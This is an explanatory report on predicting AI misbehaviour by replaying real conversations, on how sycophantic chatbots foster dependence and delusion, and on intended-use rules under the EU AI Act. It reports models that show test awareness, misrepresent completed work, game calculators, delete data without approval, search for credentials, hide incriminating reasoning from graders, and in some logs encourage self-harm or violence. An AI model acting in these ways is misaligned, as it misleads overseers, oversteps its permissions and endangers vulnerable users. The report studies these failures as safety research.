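The benefit also seems to have shrunk for newer models working as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, reports a replay of coding tasks set by OpenAI's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI cautions that the last figure is only a loose comparison because several models produced the original traffic. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI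 as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Replaying the work of agents

Chats are easier to replay than tasks in which a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services, and each result affects what it does next. By the time of the replay, those files and services have changed. Connecting the unreleased model to the current versions would be worse, since it might delete data or leak secrets during the test.

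Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. To check realism, they showed a third model the real and simulated endings of a task and asked which was real. It would pick a perfect simulation half the time. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of this material, and in 49.5% when it had all of it. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave.

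Later replays were less convincing. The simulated version won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though the judge was a newer model that may have been better at spotting flaws.

### Public data for outsiders

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), both at OpenAI, tested whether a public collection could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to have published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had five recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

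The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful. Replaying them produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although none of the models in WildChat behaved this way. In the main trial, which used three of the five models, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is hardly enough for choosing between two models.

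Outsiders usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. But the error in judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because the evidence for concealment is in the reasoning.

WildChat worked worst for faults connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agentic work, including lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and calculator hacking, and they report errors about 37 times larger in these than in other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across the eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are the agentic ones. It must use a different measure, which they do not explain. Larger errors in the agentic categories are still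 easy to believe, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll put 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misconduct, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that, since WildChat is mostly everyday chat, Petri's overall scores may mainly reflect everyday faults such as invented facts. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was o3, also from OpenAI, so the result does not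 rule out that bias.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI included experimental estimates in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and began to rely on the method more openly in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast, for instance, 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 replies.

OpenAI now predicts changes by comparing two simulations, $r(5.6 \to 5.5)$ and $r(5.5 \to 5.5)$. If the replay environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It counted a change as significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories. With about twenty categories, chance alone could produce up to two significant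 results. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the replay. That is reassuring if the repairs to the pipeline worked, since the older pipeline had nearly missed the behaviour in GPT-5.4.

OpenAI did not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. It said it had changed the pipeline so much that the predicted and observed rates were no longer comparable, and promised to prioritise such checks in future. This is a serious gap, because the check after release distinguishes a forecast from an ordinary test score. A company that improves its pipeline before every release could postpone the check indefinitely. Keeping a working copy of the old pipeline until its forecasts can be checked would avoid this with modest effort.

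The forecasts for coding agents have been somewhat more accurate. Replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI then monitored actual use inside the company and found an increase of similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks and found 34 such cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. That difference is too large to be chance, although Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

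Some of the apparent improvement may arise because graders saw less evidence of misalignment. OpenAI judges misalignment partly from the chain of thought, and it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Serious cases such as deleting data are visible in the model's actions, so they are probably less affected than milder ones such as overstated confidence. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases. The card contains no comparable forecast for ChatGPT traffic. Its main figures on harmful content come from deliberately difficult prompts.

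All of these results come from OpenAI, which tested its own products with its own graders. Williams and colleagues urge other laboratories to measure how well public conversations predict their models' behaviour, because WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users and may suit OpenAI's models best. Until another company does this, it is hard to say how well the results apply to other companies' models.

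### What a replay cannot show

Replay misses failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate could have happened 12,500 times a day. By the rule of three, a sample of 200,000 replies with no failures is still consistent with a rate three times as high. The researchers propose sampling risky kinds of conversation more heavily and then correcting for the bias.

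The trial left out temporary chats, business accounts, applications that other companies had built on the models, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had declined to share their data. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining traffic, and a larger sample of that traffic would not fill the gaps. People may well choose a temporary chat for the things they least want stored.

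Behaviour involving new features is harder to predict because no old conversation contains them. For example, ChatGPT conversations from before the launch of OpenAI's dots contain no prefix in which a dot is about to pay for something. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across the GPT-5 series, whose members worked in much the same way, don't show how well the method would work after a large step in what a model can do.

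How people use a product changes over time, even if the product stays the same. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also altering system prompts in that time. Taking prefixes only from the latest weeks would probably reduce the resulting prediction error, but it would not help with uses that begin after the release or faults that no category describes. The 20 categories did not include flattery, the fault in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, though a provider could add it.

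The method captures almost none of users' adaptation to the new model, because it regenerates only one reply. Suppose that X is slightly quicker than Y to agree with a woman's suspicions about her sister. In the replay, X adds one agreeable reply to a conversation in which Y's replies were measured. After release, X would write every reply, and she would respond to each one. The researchers also simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but their graders label only the final reply, so they might miss a fault that emerges over the whole conversation. If the woman comes back the next evening, a replay of old logs cannot include the conversations she would have had with X by then, so it would miss harms that build up over many conversations.

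## How harm builds up between a person and a chatbot

Suppose the woman who is suspicious of her sister keeps coming back to the chatbot. On the first evening she describes an argument and asks whether she was right to be angry. The chatbot replies that her anger is understandable and her sister's behaviour is manipulative. She feels better, so the next time the sisters quarrel she opens the chatbot before she rings a friend. After a month she has described a dozen quarrels to it, always from her own side, and nobody who knows her sister has heard about any of them.

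### How agreement turns into reliance

The process begins with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but an average of 51% of the replies that took a clear side backed the writer. For prompts describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side.

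People are then more likely to return to a chatbot that agrees with them. In experiments by the same researchers, participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the agreeable model more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. They often described the agreeable models as objective or fair, as the woman in the example probably would.

The system also carries the pattern forward, because a language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement. If the system has a memory, it may bring up the word "manipulative" weeks later, on an evening when the woman has not used it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that personalisation can itself make a model more sycophantic.

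Finally, providers train later models partly on people's judgements of earlier replies. If people rate agreement highly, this training can make the next model more likely to agree with all its users, as seems to have happened with the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

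The largest body of evidence from real use comes from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation can push someone in any of these directions. Anthropic illustrates them with a person who is deciding whether to quit a job:

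- *Reality distortion*: Claude leads her to false beliefs about her suitability for other work.
- *Value-judgement distortion*: she starts to weigh titles and pay above the creative work she actually cares about.
- *Action distortion*: Claude drafts a cover letter that does not express her real motives, and she sends it as written.

Losing a skill does not count by itself. The researchers give the example of a navigator who has GPS and can no longer steer by the stars, but is no less able to perceive the world or act on her values.

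A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which the user meant harm and those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, "mild" includes leaving a minor factual error uncorrected, and "severe" includes confirming a delusion. A privacy-preserving tool summarised groups of similar conversations, so the researchers could describe patterns without reading individual users' chats.

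More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The rates below, from Anthropic's summary, are best read as orders of magnitude.

| Share of conversations | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
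| Value-judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerable user | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |

Sharma and colleagues separately rated four "amplifying factors": vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or isolation; attachment to the model; dependence on it in daily life; and treating it as an authority. Reality distortion generally became more common as each factor grew more severe. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and the rates they observed would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

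The potential for distortion was much higher than average in conversations on personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. A provider that samples its traffic at random will therefore spend much of its effort reviewing the conversations where this harm is least likely.

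In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, the most common mechanism was the chatbot validating what the user already believed, with emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED". Outright fabrication was rare. Users mostly sought this confirmation and built on it, and in most of these conversations the distortion grew as the exchange went on. Distortion of value judgements and actions was usually steadier, with users returning for a verdict or a script at each new decision.

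All these figures measure the potential for disempowerment, which a doctor also has over her patients without necessarily disempowering them. The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been disempowered, such as a user who reported having sent Claude's message to an ex-partner and added "it wasn't me". They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, or about 270. They regard these as lower bounds, since people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice. But the figures could also be too high, because a person who acts on a conspiracy theory after Claude endorses it might have acted on it anyway. Anthropic describes the signs as reasonable evidence but not confirmation.

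The study examined each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether the same people came back and relied on Claude more each time, which is the central step in the loop.

### Do users reward it?

Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for distortion in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than conversations did on average.

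The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have acted against their own values, or to have adopted value judgements that were not their own, gave fewer thumbs up than average, but users who had taken up false beliefs still gave more than average. Someone who believes that Claude has uncovered a plot against him has no reason to complain, so a provider cannot rely on complaints to find such cases.

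Whether this approval makes later models worse depends on how they are trained. Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and let the preference model pick the best. Choosing from more replies gives the preference model more influence over the result, but the share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The preference model did not strongly favour such replies, as raw thumbs ratings might have done, but it did not reduce their share either. The test is rough, because the model that judged the replies sometimes labelled them differently for no apparent reason.

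In the same feedback data, distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to these models, and the data would not support doing so. The rise took several months, whereas a new model would be expected to cause a jump. People may have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started to leave feedback. Also, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback even if they haven't changed. The researchers could rule out only that the rise came entirely from a shift towards riskier topics, because the rates also rose within those topics.

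### What controlled trials have found

Usage logs show what happened but rarely why. A trial assigns people at random to different chatbots, so any later difference between the groups is due to the chatbot or to chance.

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the endorsing model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, a difference of one point on a seven-point scale, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had talked to the disapproving model apologised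 or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the endorsing one. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence.

These effects are large for one short conversation, but they overstate the effect of flattery. The other group talked to a critical chatbot, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of agreement and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

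Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed results from 1,364, each assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to no chatbot. The three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants with a chatbot held 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

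In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 points, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to people comparing the chatbot with their friends. The closer the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends did, the less satisfying they found those friends.

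The effect is small. A typical member of the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group (50% would mean no effect). Other expected harms did not appear. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were no less humble about their opinions and felt no less understood by other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other party more than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical chatbot.

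The chatbots in the three-week trial kept no memory between conversations, yet users felt increasingly understood over time, and the increase was steepest with the sycophantic chatbot. At least part of the build-up happens in the person, so switching off memory would not be enough to prevent it. Letting people choose may not help either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Most said it understood them best and was easy to talk to.

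The best-known trial of longer use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), found much less. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. They varied the mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), and measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these outcomes.

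Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used it, so heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use it heavily. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also could not show whether they would have been better off without one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller comparison of that kind, reports that people who spent at least ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot for three weeks did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health from people who played word games. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one week and after two, which could mean either that the chatbot encouraged them to seek company or that they felt a lack of it.

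### Why trials and usage data disagree

Observational studies generally link chatbots to worse outcomes than trials do. The longest, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But only 439 people answered the second survey, and the researchers' statistical adjustment for this is reliable only if they correctly modelled why people dropped out. Participants also chose whether to use a chatbot companion, so unhappiness could have led them to keep using one.

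Self-selection probably explains some of the disagreement. The short study period explains another part, since three or four weeks is a short time to study a habit that may take a year to affect a friendship. The small differences in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues could grow or level off with more time.

Trials also measure averages, which reveal little about rare and severe harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand within a month, a trial of 981 people would have a 37% chance of including no such user. If it included one, that person's score would barely change the average. The MIT and OpenAI result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of voice or topic on ordinary users, but it provides almost no evidence about the few whom a chatbot might lead into a crisis. Researchers cannot ethically assign flattering chatbots to people who are already delusional or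 suicidal, so most of what they know about such people comes from records of harm that has already happened.

### Delusions and self-harm

Journalists often use the term "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical review, prefers "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside intensive or prolonged use of AI, because nobody has yet established that AI use causes them. According to the review, most cases begin with harmless everyday use, and unusual beliefs then gradually take hold as the chatbot affirms them.

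*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the complete logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, a total of 391,562 messages. One of the 19 took their own life while messaging the chatbot. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters in 77.9% of a checked sample. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.

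Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, and more than 50% longer after a claim of sentience. The researchers leave open whether such messages keep people talking or whether people who talk for a long time are more likely to raise these subjects.

The chatbot responded inconsistently to crises. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed thoughts of violence against others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged the violence in only 16.7% of these and encouraged it in a third, although the paper elsewhere gives the rate of encouragement as 17%.

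Everyone in the sample had already reported harm, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail people in general. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the conversations. The logs do establish that the failures happened in written conversations with identifiable people, and that many came after very long contact.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation gets longer. It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards. Most tests before release consist of short exchanges, so a model can pass them and still fail in long conversations.

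In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so these shares amount to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the numbers considerably. The estimates also don't identify causes, so they count someone who was suicidal before using ChatGPT the same as someone who became suicidal while using it.

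### Lawsuits and the question of cause

The families of two teenagers who died by suicide brought the subject to wide attention. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who was 16, had used ChatGPT. In November 2025, as Moore and colleagues recount, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs.

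By October 2026 there were at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Digital Trends. The newspaper linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 to extended ChatGPT conversations. Other companies' models were also involved in some of these cases.

A count like this cannot show how many of the deaths the chatbot caused. At the World Health Organization's worldwide rate of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 70,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Many of them would have talked to it near the end, as they might have written in a diary. Seven known cases are consistent with the chatbot doing net harm or preventing far more deaths than it contributed to. The count is also certainly incomplete, because a case becomes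 known only if someone finds the conversation and makes it public.

A court has to decide a narrower question, whether the product contributed to a particular death, and a transcript is much better evidence for that than a statistic. If a chatbot discouraged a boy from telling his parents, a reader can see this in the transcript but still has to judge what he would have done otherwise.

Evidence about the whole population would have to come from comparisons, such as between similar users before and after a change in the model, and providers are best placed to make them. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of confirmed and borderline cases with independent researchers, which would be a start.

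### Are newer models safer?

OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds. It also says that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models comply with its safety policies in about 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That reduces failures by a factor of about 14, but if each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation with 100 replies would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure. In practice, failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so most users would encounter none and a few would encounter many.

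Independent tests support the improvement, though not for every company. For *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London wrote a conversation history for an invented user whose delusions escalate. They gave five models this history at three lengths, followed by worrying prompts, and had people rate the replies for risk and safety. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were rated high in risk and low in safety, while GPT-5.2 did substantially better than GPT-4o. 404 Media quoted Grok telling the user that "slipping is the point". Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro came out well over a year after GPT-4o, so newer models are not necessarily safer in such conversations. Safety seems to depend on whether the developer worked on it.

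The design isolates the effect of a long history because every model receives the same one. But this also means a model gets no credit if it would have steered the conversation elsewhere early on, so the results may underrate it.

Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely than earlier models to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Digital Trends, citing the Journal, reported this finding without giving the size of the difference.

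Invented users may not write like people in distress, so *DelusionEval* (2026) uses real transcripts. According to Stanford (2026), it places models in 589 conversation histories (12,591 messages) from 18 people who reported harm and examines how the models reply. Researchers don't have to guess what such users type, but as in any replay, the users were responding to a different model from the one being tested.

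*AI Psychosis* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. Researchers simulated users in long conversations with GPT-5 and two small open models. Delusion-related language grew over the exchanges, especially around doubts about reality and compulsive reasoning. It grew substantially less when the researchers estimated its current level and had the model take that into account in its reply. This kind of safeguard tracks how a conversation develops, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

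It also argues that less sycophantic models would be necessary but not sufficient, because users often let the chatbot judge for them without being prompted. The woman in the example might ask for a verdict on her sister every evening, and even if the verdicts were careful and balanced, the chatbot could still become the only one she asks.

### Over-reliance at work

The same process can happen at work without any emotional attachment. An employee asks a chatbot to draft a difficult email, the draft is good, and she sends it. After some months she no longer writes such emails herself, so she gets less practice and finds it harder to judge whether a draft is right. Each time she uses the chatbot, she has more reason to use it again.

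*Who's in Charge?* contains some evidence of this. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, careers were one of the most common subjects after personal relationships. Users had Claude write their interview answers and application letters, replied "perfect", and came back for the next step. A few wrote that they could no longer think for themselves. Such cases were rare. According to Anthropic, about 38% of all the conversations involved education or careers, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for distortion.

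That low rate is reassuring about values and beliefs, but it does not show that people keep their skills. Deskilling, such as the student's lost ability to plan an essay, would not show in single conversations, and the study did not try to measure it. The trouble would appear when the employee misses a serious mistake in a draft. Her employer could look for this by occasionally planting errors in drafts and checking how well she catches them. The chatbot's provider does not have that information.

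## Setting the boundaries of intended use

An employer who wants to know whether staff rely too much on a chatbot first has to decide which work the chatbot is for. The same model can tidy up a rude email and suggest which of five employees to dismiss, so organisations have to set the boundaries themselves. They mostly do this with rules for customers, descriptions of how the model should behave, lists of approved uses for their own staff, and limits in the software.

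### What each instrument controls

A provider's *usage policy* sets rules for customers. OpenAI's October 2025 policies, for example, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in listed sensitive areas, including insurance. Such policies generally allow whatever they don't forbid, so a use can be permitted without anyone having tested it or even thought of it. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, but only if it notices, and people who run published weights on their own machines have no account to close. Providers also tend not to tie their policies to particular model versions.

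OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, while its usage policies, according to the 2025 overview reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, cover how people use the products. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what the developer allows. OpenAI calls this order the chain of command.

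A company that builds on the model can use this order to set a boundary. If an insurer instructs its assistant to discuss only claims, and a customer asks for help with a tax return, the model should follow the insurer's instruction. However, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, users can explicitly override the principles that OpenAI places at user level, and context alone can override a guideline. In October OpenAI moved its rule on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the top level, which no customer can override, to user level. This may change little in practice, but deployers who relied on the old ranking would want to know.

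OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets a few "red lines" that apply everywhere, including a ban on helping with acts of violence and other severe harms, and thezvi reports that the company left them unchanged. For most other requests, OpenAI relies on the model's judgement. The revised *Model Spec* warns that a purely literal model fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", and it also warns against a model that privately decides what people really want. The model should point out what a user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to the user.

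This is a sensible way to handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it is a weak boundary because careful readers can disagree about whether the model stayed inside it. The models also do not fully follow the document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this when it published the revision.

A deployer can define intended use more specifically by keeping a *register of approved uses*. Each entry records who may use the system, for what purpose and with which data, as well as which version the approval covers, who is responsible for it and when it expires. The register only guides staff who consult it. If approval takes six weeks, an employee may well paste a customer's letter into a private chatbot account that the employer can't see.

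*Technical limits* restrict what the system can do, whatever anybody asks of it. The deployer decides which records the assistant can read, which tools it can use and who can log in. An assistant with no payment tool cannot pay anyone. But technical limits do little to restrict what the assistant says, so it can still promise a payment. Such promises can be costly. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement fare.

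### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. It defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but that one could reasonably expect, given how people behave and how the system may interact with other software, AI or not.

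Both definitions suit a saw better than a chatbot. If a chatbot's provider advertises help with anything, the intended purpose is roughly everything, and there is hardly any use left that departs from it. If the provider instead publishes a long list of exclusions, much of what people predictably do with the product becomes misuse. That second course can be convenient for the provider. The Act requires providers to assess foreseeable misuse as part of risk management for high-risk systems, so a provider that excludes all high-risk uses can largely avoid the exercise. (Providers of the most capable models have separate duties to assess systemic risks.)

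*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) offers voluntary guidance that does not assume a model has a single purpose. It advises developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses together, including disinformation and help with weapons. It also recommends that each organisation carry out the assessments for which it has the necessary information or ability, or substantially more of either than others in the supply chain. On that principle, a model's developer would assess how much the model could help someone make weapons, and an insurer would assess whether its assistant makes false promises about claims.

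### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

The AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, among them evaluating workers and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. The provider of a high-risk system carries most of the burden. It has to run a risk-management process, write technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the Act and monitor it after sale. A deployer's duties are lighter, chiefly to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

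- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The rule on changing a system's purpose expressly covers general-purpose AI systems. Suppose an insurer buys an assistant to handle home insurance claims, a use that is not on the high-risk list. If the insurer then uses it to score applicants for health cover, the insurer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The seller is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still supply information and technical access unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Sellers therefore have good reason to include this restriction in their terms, and a deployer who ignores it takes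 on a provider's duties without a right to the documents needed to carry them out.

Article 25 works best when a company decides on a new purpose, but the purpose can also change without any decision. A team leader might start pasting her staff's claims conversations into the assistant and asking who is performing worst. She has not changed the software, yet evaluating workers is on the high-risk list. The article does not specify how many team leaders have to do this before the insurer has changed the intended purpose.

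The definitions in Article 3 have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 25 is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems. Under the 2024 text, that part was due to apply to uses such as insurance pricing from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company checking its deadline should use the current consolidated text, because the 2024 dates may have changed.

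### Borrowing from automated driving

Engineers of automated vehicles have dealt with a similar problem, since "driving" is also too broad a task to approve all at once. They use an *operational design domain*, which the engineering body SAE International defines as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. These can include road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below 60 kilometres an hour, without snow. The system must not drive outside these conditions. If snow starts to fall during a journey, a highly automated car must bring itself to a safe state, for instance by pulling over, while a less automated one asks the driver to take over.

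Much of this applies to language models. A deployer can write down the conditions in advance, test the system within them, prepare a fallback for when a condition no longer holds, and widen one condition at a time. This approach works best for conditions that ordinary software can check before the assistant replies, such as who has logged in, which product they own and which tools are connected.

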